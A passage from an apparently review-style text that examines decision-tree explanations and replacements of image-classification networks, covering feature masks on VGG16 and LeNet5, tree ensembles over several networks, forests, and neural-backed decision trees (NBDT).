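A mask that sends every image to a particular leaf has to control every split on the path to that leaf. Hada and colleagues work out a mask for each split and then combine them. If any split requires removing a feature, the combined mask removes it. Otherwise, the mask keeps the feature if at least one split requires keeping it. A feature that no split on the path uses can take any value.

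For example, suppose images that go right at the split above reach a second split with weights 1, 0, −2 and −3, and the target leaf is on its right. The image (4, 2, 1, 5) has a sum of 4 − 2 − 15 = −13 at the second split, so without a mask it goes left. Going right at the first split requires removing features 2 and 3, and going right at the second requires removing features 3 and 4. The combined mask keeps only feature 1, which changes the image to (4, 0, 0, 0). The sums at the two splits are then 8 and 4, so the image goes right at both and reaches the target leaf.

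If a feature pushes the image in the correct direction at one split and the wrong direction at another, the combined mask removes it. Hada and colleagues warn that the method fails if this removes every feature, but it can also fail when some features remain. At each split where the image should go left, the mask must keep at least one feature with a negative weight. Otherwise the sum is zero and the image goes right. This is unlikely to be a problem when each split has dozens of weights.

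Hada and colleagues use masks to seek three outcomes:

| Intended outcome | Where the mask acts | What holds in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Every image becomes class k | all splits on the path to a leaf for k | every image reaches that leaf |
| No image becomes class k | the split just above each leaf for k | no image reaches a leaf for k, but other images may change class |
| Class k₁ becomes its sibling k₂ | the split just above both leaves | no image reaches that leaf for k₁, but some may end up in classes other than k₂ |

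The guarantees for the last two outcomes are weaker because a feature can appear at several splits. Removing it to control a split near the leaves can also divert images at splits higher up. The effect is confined to one split only if no other split uses the same features.

If k₁ has a single leaf whose sibling is a leaf for k₂, the second and third outcomes require the same mask. In the LeNet5 tree, 4 has one leaf and that leaf's sibling is a leaf for 9, so the mask that removes the features favouring 4 over 9 is used for both "no image becomes a 4" and "4s become 9s". The two tests differ only in what counts as success. An image of a 4 that the network relabels as a 1 passes the first test but fails the second.

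Masking features tests the tree because the network may not produce these outcomes. Every unit in the first fully connected layer of g computes its own weighted sum of all the features, so removing even a few features can change thousands of sums, including those that matter for other classes. The network may also still recognize the original class from features that the tree ignores.

### Results on VGG16 and LeNet5

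Hada and colleagues applied their masks to all the training and test images and compared the network's predictions before and after. They present the results as confusion matrices, colour-coded grids with a row for each original prediction and a column for each prediction under the mask. If a mask makes the network classify every image as a goldfish, the whole goldfish column is yellow and the rest of the grid is blue.

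On VGG16, the masks designed to make the network assign every image to a chosen class worked for all sixteen classes. Hada and colleagues report that a mask needs to remove around 200 of the 8,192 features, or 2.4%. This is plausible for a whole path. Splits in the λ = 1 tree average at least 72 weights, so five or six of them have 360 to 430 in total, and about half of those would push in the wrong direction. A mask for a single split would need to remove far fewer features, perhaps 36.

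The other two kinds of mask were less reliable. Masks for preventing a class worked better for some classes than others, and some images kept their original class. For the third outcome, Hada and colleagues show six examples: airliner to warplane, school bus to fire engine, container ship to speedboat, and the reverse of each. These usually worked, with some errors. The 2022 account describes the errors as images of k₁ that went to a class other than k₂, while the 2024 workshop paper describes them as images from other classes that became k₂. The second description fits the faint vertical bar in the grids, because a vertical bar at k₂ means images from many rows moved there.

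All six examples swap a vehicle with a similar one. A small change should be enough to make the network confuse the two, so these examples are a fairly easy test. A swap between unlike siblings, such as the λ = 33 tree's bald eagle and coral reef, would be a harder test.

The results on LeNet5 were similar, with masks that removed around 40 of the 800 features, or 5%. Making the network classify every image as a chosen digit worked for all ten digits. Swapping siblings worked well, although a few images of other digits were also classified as k₂. Preventing a digit left the classification of some images unchanged. On both networks, the masks worked slightly better on training images than on test images, as one would expect if the tree matches the network more closely on its training images.

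Hada and colleagues also tried the masks on a photograph from outside their data set. Without a mask, the network gave "bald eagle" almost no probability. It predicted "bald eagle" with high confidence under the eagle mask, and "Siberian husky" under the husky mask.

### Keeping only the features the tree uses

A different test removes every feature that the tree ignores. This can't change the tree's predictions, because those features have no weight at any split, but it should change g's predictions if g relies on any of them.

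For VGG16, the mask removes 6,826 features (83%) and keeps 1,366. Hada and colleagues report that the network still made the same predictions. On LeNet5, removing the 295 unused features (37%) also had almost no effect. They infer that the unused features are practically redundant, or useful for only a few images.

This is good evidence that the tree's features are enough for g, but not that g needs them, since another set might work just as well. That possibility is serious for VGG16, where every position in a feature map can respond to the whole image. A random choice of 1,366 features would include at least one position from about 95% of the 512 maps. If positions in the same map carry similar information, those features might preserve most of the network's accuracy too. Hada and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen features, so it's hard to tell how much the tree's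 selection matters.

The number of removed features also overstates the change, because ReLU already sets many features to zero for any given image, and removing those has no effect. The average number of active features removed per image would be more useful.

### Fashion-MNIST

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán applied more drastic masks to their LeNet-5 clothing classifier, keeping only the features with nonzero weights at a chosen split and setting the rest to zero. When they passed the result through the network's fully connected layers, the network could predict only certain classes. They take this as evidence that the tree had found specialised units.

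The paper shows six of these masks, from three trees that have 33 splits in total. Five of the masks each come from a single split with between 20 and 104 nonzero weights. If those masks keep only the features their split uses, they remove between 74% and 95% of the network's 400 features. The sixth mask uses the positive weights from part of the α = 1 tree.

| Network | Test | Features removed | Result |
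|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | every image to one class | about 200 of 8,192 | works for all 16 classes |
| VGG16 | keep the tree's features | 6,826 of 8,192 | predictions stay almost the same |
| LeNet5 on MNIST | every image to one class | about 40 of 800 | works for all 10 digits |
| LeNet5 on MNIST | keep the tree's features | 295 of 800 | predictions stay almost the same |
| LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST | keep one split's features | 296 to 380 of 400 | the network predicts only some classes |

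The Fashion-MNIST masks are harder to interpret than the others. Almost any mask that removes 380 of 400 features would probably leave the network able to predict only a few classes, so we need to know whether those are the classes below the chosen split. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that they designed the masks to guide images to particular splits and to predict the classes at the leaves there, but they don't state how often this happened. It is also unclear how the masks guide an image to a split, because that requires controlling the splits above it, and keeping the features with nonzero weights at that split doesn't control them.

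Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán claim in their abstract that small groups of units are "entirely responsible" for classification into specific classes. Masking shows that a small group of features can be enough for the network to predict a class when most of the others are turned off. It can't establish the stronger claim, because features outside the group might still contribute when the full network classifies an image.

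### Masks from simpler models

The tree's masks would be weak evidence if almost any mask could control the network. Hada and colleagues therefore made masks from two other models trained on VGG16's features, the sparse linear classifier and the CART tree, and tried to make the network assign every image to a chosen class. The linear masks failed for all sixteen classes, and the CART masks also failed.

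The contrast with the oblique tree is most striking for the linear classifier, whose test error of 9.84% is close to that of the λ = 33 tree. Low accuracy therefore can't easily explain why the linear classifier's masks failed. But the comparison may not be fair, because Hada and colleagues say only that these masks use class-specific features and don't give a rule for choosing them.

A linear classifier also has a guaranteed mask, under assumptions similar to those for the tree. To make class k win, the mask can keep only the features whose weight for k is larger than for every other class. Since no feature is negative, each kept feature adds at least as much to k's score as to any other. Class k then wins as long as at least one kept feature is active and the biases are negligible. Testing this mask in VGG16 would show whether the tree captures something the linear classifier does not,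 or whether Hada and colleagues chose a poor way to read the linear weights.

CART's failure is less surprising. The tree misclassifies more than a fifth of the test images, so its splits are a poor guide to the network. The method for making masks also suits CART poorly, because each split compares one feature with a threshold that usually isn't zero. Setting the feature to zero can send an image to the low side of the threshold, but sending it to the high side requires raising the feature's value. Even the longest path has only 54 splits, so a mask changes at most 54 of the 8,192 features, and the network may be able to use others that are correlated with them.

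### Unfamiliar feature vectors

The network's classifier g learned from the features of real images, and a masked vector may be unlike any of them. Any real photograph leaves many features at zero, so a single zero is normal. Unusual combinations are more of a concern, such as when every unit that favours wolves over cats is set to zero but the units usually active with them stay active. Training did not determine how g should respond to such combinations.

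Dropout can make a network better at handling missing inputs. Hada and colleagues used it in both of the networks they studied, but only on the outputs of fully connected layers. It never removed features in z, so g was not trained with masks like these.

A mask may fail even if the tree describes how g treats real images, because g may behave oddly on the unrealistic vector that masking produces. A successful mask shows that the removed features affect g, but they may have a different effect when the whole vector is realistic. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's standard of equivalence covers only real data, whereas masking tests whether the tree and the network match on other feature vectors. The masks' success is therefore more informative than Hada and colleagues suggest. They say it is to be expected because the tree and the network make similar predictions, but similar predictions on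 real images don't imply similar responses to masked feature vectors.

One of their own examples suggests that an actual image can sometimes produce features close to a masked vector. When they cropped the photograph from outside the data set by hand, its features resembled those produced by the husky mask. They got a similar match by automatically selecting three patches of the photograph. This is a single example, though, and a cropped photograph is itself unusual.

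A more systematic test could replace the masked features with realistic values instead of zeros, such as their values in a random training image of another class. If the husky mask only works with zeros, its effect probably depends on the unusual input. Retraining g on masked features would also make them familiar, but the retrained classifier would no longer be the one the tree is supposed to explain.

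### Missing rates and random masks

The confusion matrices show the overall pattern but not the exact success rates. If a mask meant to make VGG16 classify every image as a goldfish failed on 5% of the test set (160 images), the column would still look almost solid yellow. Hada and colleagues say that the masks work on most images but give no percentages. They also don't say what values the free entries take in the network, where, unlike in the tree, every feature can affect the result.

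Neither they nor Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report results for random masks of the same size. This comparison is less important for the tests that turn every image into a chosen class. A random mask might push many images towards one class, but rarely the intended one. Sixteen random masks are very unlikely to each produce a different, intended class, so these results are hard to attribute to chance. The comparison is essential for the tests that keep only certain features, because a redundant network could pass them with many different sets of features.

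The additions uⱼ need a separate check. As Hada and colleagues note, replacing every image's features with one fixed vector would also control the tree, and it would control g if g assigns that vector to the intended class. This would show nothing about how g uses the original features. The additions in their masks are supposed to be small, but Hada and colleagues don't report the sizes. Repeating the tests with uⱼ = 0 would show how much of the effect comes from removing features.

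Even with these gaps, the masks partly answer Rudin. Hada and colleagues derived them from the tree's weights, without searching for changes that would make g misclassify images, and g's output matched the predictions in most cases. This would be surprising if the tree used features that did not affect g's output. The masks that make g assign every image to one class are the strongest evidence, because they work for every class and change only a small share of the features.

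These results don't show that g combines the features in the same order or the same groups as the tree. A mask for one leaf can succeed if the features along its path favour that class in g, whatever the hierarchy above the leaf. Hada and colleagues describe a fourth kind of mask that would test the hierarchy better. It controls a split near the root, making a whole group of classes unreachable in the tree. If the network then stopped predicting those classes and no others, and still separated the remaining classes, the hierarchy would describe something about g as well as about the tree. Hada and colleagues report no results for this mask.

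## Trees and forests built for accuracy and speed

The mimic trees had to be simple enough to read, and researchers tried them on only a few networks. A tree built for accuracy or speed can be harder to read and doesn't have to match any particular network's predictions. Carreira-Perpiñán's group has used sparse oblique trees for this purpose on networks with up to 110 layers.

The usual way to make a classifier more accurate is to train a larger network, but the gains soon shrink. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. A ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, has a test error of 6.97% on this task with 56 layers and 0.85 million parameters. A 110-layer ResNet with twice as many parameters has an error of 6.43%, but one with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters does worse than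 either, at 7.93%. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán's *A Simple, Effective Way to Improve Neural Net Classification* (2021) proposes combining existing networks instead of training a larger one.

### One tree on the features of several networks

Their method keeps the networks fixed. It runs each image through every network and takes the outputs of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. It then joins these outputs into one list of features and uses TAO to train a single sparse oblique tree on that list to predict the true class.

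For CIFAR-10, Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán trained VGGs with 11, 13 and 16 layers and ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers. For CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs but 100 classes, they downloaded three VGGs, three ResNets and three DenseNets that others had trained. Each layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They tried 31 combinations of two to four networks, and the tree's test error was always lower than that of the best network in the combination, by 5% to 15% of that network's error.

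For the VGGs on CIFAR-10, they also compared the tree with two simpler ways of combining networks. Averaging takes the mean of the networks' class probabilities and predicts the class with the highest mean. Stacking trains a logistic regression on those probabilities. The test errors were:

| Networks | Best single network | Averaging | Stacking | Tree on joined features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 and VGG13 | 6.48% | 6.23% | 6.11% | 5.98% |
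| VGG11 and VGG16 | 6.41% | 6.13% | 6.16% | 5.95% |
| VGG13 and VGG16 | 6.41% | 5.73% | 5.70% | 5.63% |
| All three | 6.41% | 5.65% | 5.68% | 5.60% |

Most of the improvement comes from having several networks. With all three VGGs, averaging misclassifies 76 fewer test images than VGG16 alone, and the tree misclassifies five fewer than averaging. The tree's largest lead over averaging is 25 images, for VGG11 and VGG13. The tree made the fewest errors in all four rows, but the rows share the same three networks, and Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

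A linear classifier on the joined features would have been a useful comparison. Stacking uses only the class probabilities, so the tree's advantage could come from its richer inputs rather than its splits. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán say that a tree isn't strictly necessary, though they value its speed and ability to select features.

The gain was larger on CIFAR-100. The three DenseNets together have about 2.8 million parameters, and the best has a test error of 22.01%. The tree on their joined features reduced this to 19.07%. A method that trains several branches of one network together reached 19.95% with 2.3 million parameters. A single DenseNet with 15.3 million parameters had the lowest error, 17.60%, so joining small networks gives part of the improvement of a much larger network with far fewer parameters.

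### Which features the tree keeps

Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán don't report how many features the joined trees keep from each network. These counts would help test their suggestion that the combinations work because features from different networks are less correlated. For example, if a tree on three VGGs used almost none of VGG11's features, those features would probably be redundant.

They do report which layers a tree draws on within a single network. They trained trees on ResNet56 and VGG16 using the penultimate layer alone, then added earlier layers one at a time. The test error fell very slightly and then rose, probably because the tree began to overfit, and adding the pixels didn't help either. With all the layers available, the tree kept 59% of the features in VGG16's penultimate layer and at most 11% of those in any earlier one. For ResNet56, these figures were 48% and 19%.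 (They appear to be shares of each layer's own features, since they don't add up to 100%.)

This suggests that the penultimate layer contains the information from earlier layers that is needed for classification. A tree that explains a network's last step can therefore leave out the earlier layers without losing accuracy, but more of the network goes unexplained. The VGG16 here has 14.72 million parameters, about 14.71 million of them in its thirteen convolutional layers. That leaves room for only a single linear layer of roughly 5,000 parameters, so a tree on this network's penultimate features has very little left to explain. By comparison, the VGG16 that Hada and colleagues studied has 50 million weights after its convolutional layers.

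### Why these trees are hard to read

After pruning, the trees usually have a depth of only two or three. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, too few to give each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes its own leaf, so each leaf contains a softmax classifier instead of a fixed label. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for every class and turns the sums into probabilities. The splits only choose which of these few linear classifiers to use.

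Each VGG supplies 512 penultimate features, so a tree built on three VGGs can use 1,536. A leaf that used them all for ten classes would have 15,360 weights. The tree's depth is almost no guide to how long an explanation would be, because the leaves do most of the classification. The masks that Hada and colleagues designed wouldn't carry over directly, because reaching a particular leaf here doesn't determine the class.

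The joined tree also isn't a mimic, since it learns from the true labels and has no single teacher. Based on their error rates, the tree on all three VGGs and VGG16 must disagree on at least 0.81% of the test images and could disagree on up to 12.01%. This disagreement isn't a flaw, because the tree is meant to correct the networks' mistakes, but its higher accuracy isn't evidence that it explains any of the networks.

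### What replacing layers can save

Training the tree took at most 18 minutes in the largest experiments. The tree accounts for only 0.1% of the inference time and 1.3% of the memory, and the networks that compute the features account for nearly all the rest. A combination of three networks therefore takes about as much time and memory to run as the three separately. To make a network faster, the tree has to replace layers that are slow to run.

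Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán claim that a hybrid of convolutional layers and a tree can predict "with much faster inference" than the original network. This seems doubtful for their own LeNet-5. In the classic design, the two convolutional layers perform about 358,000 multiplications per image and the fully connected layers about 59,000, so replacing the fully connected layers can remove at most 14% of the multiplications.

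The reason is that a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions, whereas a fully connected layer uses each weight once per image. Fully connected layers can thus hold most of a network's weights and still do little of its arithmetic. The layer sizes of Hada and colleagues' VGG16 show what replacing different parts of it would remove, before adding the small cost of the replacement:

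| Layers replaced | Features the replacement reads | Weights removed | Multiplications removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 8,192 | 50 million (77%) | 50 million (4%) |
| Those and the last 3 convolutional layers | 8,192 | 57 million (88%) | 164 million (13%) |
| Those and the last 6 convolutional layers | 16,384 | 63 million (97%) | 541 million (42%) |

Replacing g alone makes this network much smaller but hardly reduces the arithmetic. Reducing it substantially requires replacing convolutional layers too, which leaves the tree with less processed features. In the MNIST experiments, oblique trees made about three times as many errors on raw pixels as on LeNet5's final convolutional features, which gives some idea of the difficulty. The last few convolutional layers of a deep network should be easier to replace than all of them, but the table doesn't show how much accuracy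 would be lost with each replacement.

The number of multiplications is also an imperfect guide to running time. When a network classifies one image at a time, fetching 50 million weights from memory can take longer than multiplying by them, so removing g may save more than 4% of the time. But a tree's branching can use a processor less efficiently than a dense layer does. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) examines tree-structured layers in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In a layer of depth 6, each input follows only one path and leaves more than 94% of the nodes idle. The layers ran faster than dense ones, but they performed fewer operations per second, so the running time fell by a smaller factor than the number of operations.

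### Forests in place of layers

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán acknowledge that a single tree may not be able to match the layers it replaces while remaining interpretable, depending on how complex those layers are. When interpretability isn't required, a forest (a set of trees whose outputs are combined) is a natural alternative. *Faster neural net inference via forests of sparse oblique decision trees*, by Idelbayev, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, replaces fully connected layers and some convolutional ones with a small forest. UC Merced lists the paper as due to appear at ICPR 2026, a pattern recognition conference, but the work is several years older. Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Manifold Regularization*, lists it as an unpublished manuscript from 2021.

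A forest can make finer distinctions than one tree of the same depth. A tree with 16 fixed-output leaves divides the feature space into 16 regions and produces the same output throughout each one. Three such trees have 48 leaves in total, but an image reaches one leaf in each tree, so there are up to 16³ = 4,096 combinations of leaves, and the sum of the trees' scores can be different for each. A single tree would need up to 4,096 leaves to do the same.

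Combining trees also reduces the effect of chance in training. As Zharmagambetov points out, most training algorithms can produce a completely different tree after a small change in the data, partly because a greedy algorithm's early errors accumulate further down the tree. Trees often make different errors, which partly cancel when a forest averages their predictions.

A forest of oblique trees can be trained by gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the previous ones. In *Pushing the Envelope of Gradient Boosting Forests via Globally-Optimized Oblique Trees*, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022) found that boosted oblique trees consistently beat forests of axis-aligned trees on test accuracy while using many fewer trees. Boosting leaves earlier trees fixed, whereas Forest Alternating Optimization, which the group introduced in 2023, updates them. It optimizes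 each tree in turn with TAO and then the leaves of all the trees together. UC Merced states that each update lowers the objective for the whole forest.

*The Tree Ensemble Layer* describes a forest of soft trees that forms a layer inside a neural network, so gradient descent can train the two together. To save time, the layer gives many branches a probability of exactly zero and skips the calculations below them. Replacing the dense layers of convolutional networks with this layer reduced the number of parameters by a factor of eight.

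### Cheap to run, expensive to read

An image follows one path through each hard tree, so running a forest takes little more computation than evaluating those paths. *Hinge Regression Trees and HRT-Boost* (2026) measures this computation by averaging the operations over each tree's root-to-leaf paths and, for a boosted forest, summing the averages across trees. This weights all leaves equally, regardless of how many images reach them, so an average over images would be closer to the computation used in practice.

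The longest path in the VGG16 tree that Hada and colleagues chose takes roughly 430 multiplications. Ten trees of that size would need about 4,300, less than 0.01% of the 50 million in the fully connected layers, so speed alone is almost no reason to use one tree instead of ten.

Understanding a prediction from those ten trees requires examining ten paths, up to 4,300 weights, and the sum of ten leaf scores. The forest also has no single class hierarchy. One tree might separate vehicles from animals at its root while another separates water from land, and neither split alone would describe how the forest classifies an image.

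Masks would also be harder to design for a forest. A mask for a single tree has to control only one path. A mask for ten trees would have to control ten, and many more features would push the right way in one tree and the wrong way in another, so the mask might remove nearly everything useful. It would be better to choose a mask that gives the intended class the highest total score, even if some trees still favour another class. But the researcher would have to search for that mask, whereas a single tree's weights show directly which features to remove.

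## Trees built from the last layer of large classifiers

The mimic trees described so far handled at most sixteen classes, and TAO had to search for every split. In *NBDT* (2020), Wan and colleagues avoid this search by calculating the splits from the network's final-layer weights. The resulting neural-backed decision trees (NBDTs) extend to the full ImageNet task, which has 1,000 classes.

The method suits networks like ResNets, whose final layers differ from those of LeNet5 and the VGG16 that Hada and colleagues studied. After its last convolutional layer, a ResNet averages each feature map into a single number. In ResNet18, z therefore has only 512 entries, each representing a whole map instead of one position, and g is the single linear layer that turns z into class scores. The score for class k is w_k·z plus a bias, where w_k is that class's row of weights. The NBDT rule leaves out the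 bias.

### From class weights to splits

If two classes have similar rows of weights, the network gives them similar scores on most images. To build a hierarchy from these similarities, Wan and colleagues scale every row to the same length, put each class in its own group, and repeatedly join the two most similar groups until one remains. The joins form a binary tree with one leaf per class, so K classes give K − 1 splits.

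Each leaf keeps its class's row as its vector. Each inner node i gets the average over the set L(i) of classes below it:

nᵢ = (1/|L(i)|) Σ w_k, summed over the classes k in L(i).

At a node with children A and B, the image goes to A if n_A·z > n_B·z. Subtracting the right-hand side from both sides gives

(n_A − n_B)·z > 0,

which is an oblique split with weights n_A − n_B and a threshold of zero. Including the biases would only make the threshold nonzero.

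Each split can be read more simply as a comparison between the average scores of two groups of classes, because n_A is an average of rows and n_A·z is therefore the average score that the network gives the classes in A. Anyone with the network's class scores can follow the tree without looking at the features.

### An example with four classes

Suppose a network has three features and these final weights:

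| Class | Weights | Score on image 1, z = (2, 1, 0.5) | Score on image 2, z = (1, 0.8, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 0, 2) | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| dog | (4, 0, −2) | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| car | (0, 4, 1) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| truck | (1, 4, 0) | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The rows for car and truck point in the most similar directions, with a cosine of 0.94, so the clustering joins them first. It then joins cat and dog, whose cosine is 0.6, because every remaining alternative is much less similar. The root separates animals from vehicles, and its two children have the vectors (4, 0, 0) and (0.5, 4, 0.5). The root's split is therefore

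3.5z₁ − 4z₂ − 0.5z₃ > 0,

with animals on the positive side.

For image 1, the sum is 7 − 4 − 0.25 = 2.75, so the image goes to the animal branch. This equals the difference between the two average scores, 8 and 5.25. Cat then scores higher than dog, so the tree predicts cat, as the network does.

For image 2, the network scores cat far above the other classes, but the sum at the root is 3.5 − 3.2 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the tree sends the image to the vehicle branch and labels it a car. This happens because the low score for dog pulls the animals' average down to 4, while car and truck average 4.3. A tree made directly from a network's weights can therefore disagree with the network even on images the network classifies confidently.

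### Hard and soft inference

Following one path in this way is hard inference. In soft inference, each node gives its children probabilities by applying a softmax to their scores. With two children, this means

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(n_A − n_B)·z)),

and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. The prediction is the class with the highest product.

On image 2, the root is narrowly wrong, giving vehicles a probability of 0.57 and animals 0.43. The animals' split gives cat 0.99, whereas the vehicles' split gives car only 0.55. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.42 for cat and 0.32 for car, so soft inference correctly predicts cat.

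Wan and colleagues found soft inference more accurate for this reason. But the explanation is harder to follow, because the predicted class may not be under the root's most likely child. *ViTree* (2024), which proposes a single-path tree for vision transformers, argues that soft trees lose the clarity of a single path. Panda and colleagues classify NBDT as a soft tree.

### Training the network to suit the tree

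Ordinary training gives the correct class a higher score than each of the others. It does nothing to ensure that the correct group has a higher average, and image 2 shows why that matters. Wan and colleagues therefore add a tree supervision loss and train the network on

β · (−log p_net(y)) + ω · (−log p_tree(y)),

where y is the correct class, p_net is the network's usual probability and p_tree is the product along the tree's path. The weights β and ω change during training. The second one starts at zero and grows, because the hierarchy is of little use to the network before the class weights have taken shape.

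This loss changes what the network learns. Suppose that image 2 shows a cat, and that training raises the score for dog from 1.6 to 2.6. The network's own probability for cat falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79, so the ordinary loss discourages the change. But the average for animals rises to 4.5, above the vehicles' 4.3, and p_tree for cat rises from 0.42 to 0.54, so the tree loss encourages it. After enough such changes, classes in the same group tend to get similar scores, and the averages become a better guide to the correct group.

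Wan and colleagues fix the hierarchy and adjust the network to match it, whereas a mimic tree is trained to match a fixed network. Their finished tree may describe the retrained network well, but it doesn't necessarily describe the original one, which someone may already be using and want to understand.

*NBDT* reports in its abstract that the extra loss improves the original model's accuracy by up to 2%. If this means two percentage points, a retrained network with that gain must classify at least 2% of the test images differently from the original, and probably more, since some changes would have been for the worse. The higher accuracy is useful, but the changed predictions make the tree less suitable as an explanation of the original network.

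### Accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet

According to an article in which Wan and colleagues present the method to a wider audience, decision trees had lagged behind neural networks by up to 40% on image classification. Almost all of that gap disappears when the tree keeps the network's features. *NBDT* claims that its trees match or outperform modern networks on CIFAR and ImageNet. The ImageNet results for trees with the extra training are below, with the range of agreement that the two accuracies allow:

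| Architecture | Original network | Tree | Possible agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-Small | 77.23% | 76.60% | 53.8% to 99.4% |
| ResNet18 | 60.76% | 61.26% | 22.0% to 99.5% |

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the EfficientNet tree makes 315 more errors than EfficientNet, and the ResNet18 tree makes 250 fewer than ResNet18. These are small differences for a task with 1,000 classes. However, this ResNet18 is a weak baseline, because widely used weights for the same architecture reach almost 70% accuracy. A tree might not improve on a better-trained network.

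TinyImageNet is an intermediate task with 200 classes and photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. The paper reports the ResNet18 tree's accuracy on it as 64.23% in some tables and 63.77% in others. This discrepancy is about as large as either difference on ImageNet, so claims that a tree beats its network by half a point deserve some caution.

Wan and colleagues also evaluated trees without the extra loss, but only for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They report no ImageNet result for a tree built directly from the original network's weights. That comparison would matter most for explaining an existing network, because it would show how well the averages work before any retraining.

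They don't report how often a tree and its network agree either, and accuracy alone doesn't determine this. With error rates near 39%, a ResNet18 and its tree could disagree on most images. This is very unlikely for two classifiers with the same hierarchy and similar features, but they might agree on 80% of images or on 98%. Measuring agreement takes no extra training, as the tree and the linear layer can use the same features.

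### Few decisions, but dense weights

A CIFAR-10 tree has nine splits, which a person can easily take in. An ImageNet tree has 999, although a single prediction passes through only a small share of them. A perfectly balanced tree can reach any of the 1,000 classes in at most ten splits, but clustering usually produces some longer paths.

These trees are small only in their number of decisions. Nothing in the training pushes weights to zero, so a split in a ResNet18 tree generally uses all 512 features, and a path of ten splits uses about 5,120 weights. The longest path in the tree Hada and colleagues chose for VGG16 on 16 classes uses roughly 430 weights. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out that a person can see a split's boundary on a plot if the split combines two features, but not if it combines more.

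Dense weights also rule out the masks that worked on VGG16. The rule for building a mask still applies to a ResNet18, because its features are averages of ReLU outputs, and so never negative, and the splits have thresholds of zero. But a mask for a whole path keeps only the features that push the image along that path at every split. If about half the features do so at each split, and the splits are unrelated, ten splits leave 1 in 1,024, or less than one feature out of 512. Related splits would leave more, but probably too few to be realistic inputs for g.

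Large classifiers can be accurate with a sparse final layer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) fine-tuned networks with a sparse last layer and reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with only 0.24% of that layer's weights nonzero. For a network with 2,048 final features, that would be about five features per class.

Starting from such a layer would make some of the tree's splits readable, because a split between two single classes would use at most about ten features. The root might still use most of the features, since it averages hundreds of classes that each use a different handful. Making the root readable would probably require a penalty on the splits themselves.

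### What the inner nodes mean

Wan and colleagues give each inner node a name as well as a vector. They name it after the closest ancestor that all the classes below it share in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. A node above cat and dog might be named "carnivore". A prediction then reads as a sequence such as animal, carnivore, cat.

The name comes from the class labels, not from anything the network computes. If the clustering joins birds with airplanes because both appear against the sky, their closest shared ancestor is something as vague as "object", which doesn't mention the sky. The opposite error is more misleading, because a node can separate all the animals from all the vehicles by their surroundings and still get the names "animal" and "vehicle".

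Wan and colleagues test a node's name with images of classes that the network never saw in training. If they have named a node in a CIFAR-10 tree "animals versus vehicles", they can run images of elephants, which are not among the ten classes, through it and count how many go to the animal side. If few do, the name is wrong and they try another. *NBDT* reports that its trees generalise to unseen classes better than ordinary networks by up to 16%.

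A node that had only memorised the ten classes would fail this test, but passing it doesn't establish what the node detects. Most photographs of elephants show grass or trees, so a node that responds to vegetation would also send elephants to the animal side. Testing unseen classes that separate the two explanations, such as tractors in fields and sharks in open water, would give stronger evidence. The same problem affects the hierarchy for VGG16, where Hada and colleagues suspected that background explained much of the grouping.

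Wan and colleagues also surveyed users, who were better at spotting the network's mistakes with the tree's sequence of decisions than with saliency maps. If the sequence for a picture of a dog begins with "vehicle", users can easily see that something is wrong. This is useful, but the groups' names could help users spot mistakes even if the network separates the groups by background.

Later papers disagree about how interpretable the inner nodes are. *A Survey of Neural Trees* says that a class hierarchy makes a model more interpretable because every node has its own intermediate task. *Vehicle Behavior Prediction by Episodic-Memory Implanted NDT* (2024) groups NBDT with trees that explain the path to a prediction but not the individual decisions along it, unlike trees such as ProtoTree, in which each node compares the image with a learned prototype. The criticism seems right, because a person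 can see which classes are on either side of a split and check whether the image went the right way, but can't tell from the 512 weights why it went that way.

Comparing the hierarchy with random ones is one way to check it as a whole. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) does this for a ResNet-34 that classifies 80.4% of CIFAR-100's test images correctly. CIFAR-100 officially groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses. The paper kept the shape of this tree, shuffled the classes among its leaves 1,000 times, and used entropy to measure how evenly the network's errors spread across the tree's levels. The entropy was 0.576 for the official tree and averaged 0.632 for the random ones, so the errors follow the official grouping more closely than expected by chance.

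The network in that experiment had no tree loss, so even an ordinary ResNet seems to learn something like a hierarchy of classes. But it may not decide on a superclass before a class, since similar images would produce a similar pattern of errors however the network worked. For NBDTs, it would be useful to compare against a network retrained with a random hierarchy. If that network's tree were nearly as accurate, high accuracy would show that the network can adapt to almost any tree, and would be weak support for the node names.

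### Residual networks and transformers since 2025

An obvious next step after NBDT is to train a sparse oblique tree on the features of a fixed ResNet or vision transformer and measure both the tree's size and its agreement with the original classifier. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both measurements for an oblique tree on either kind of network. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán name LeNet and VGG as the larger networks that trees have been trained to mimic.

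The number of features doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Panda and colleagues trained oblique trees by gradient descent on data with up to 780 features, more than ResNet18 passes to its last layer. But their data had at most 26 classes, far fewer than ImageNet.

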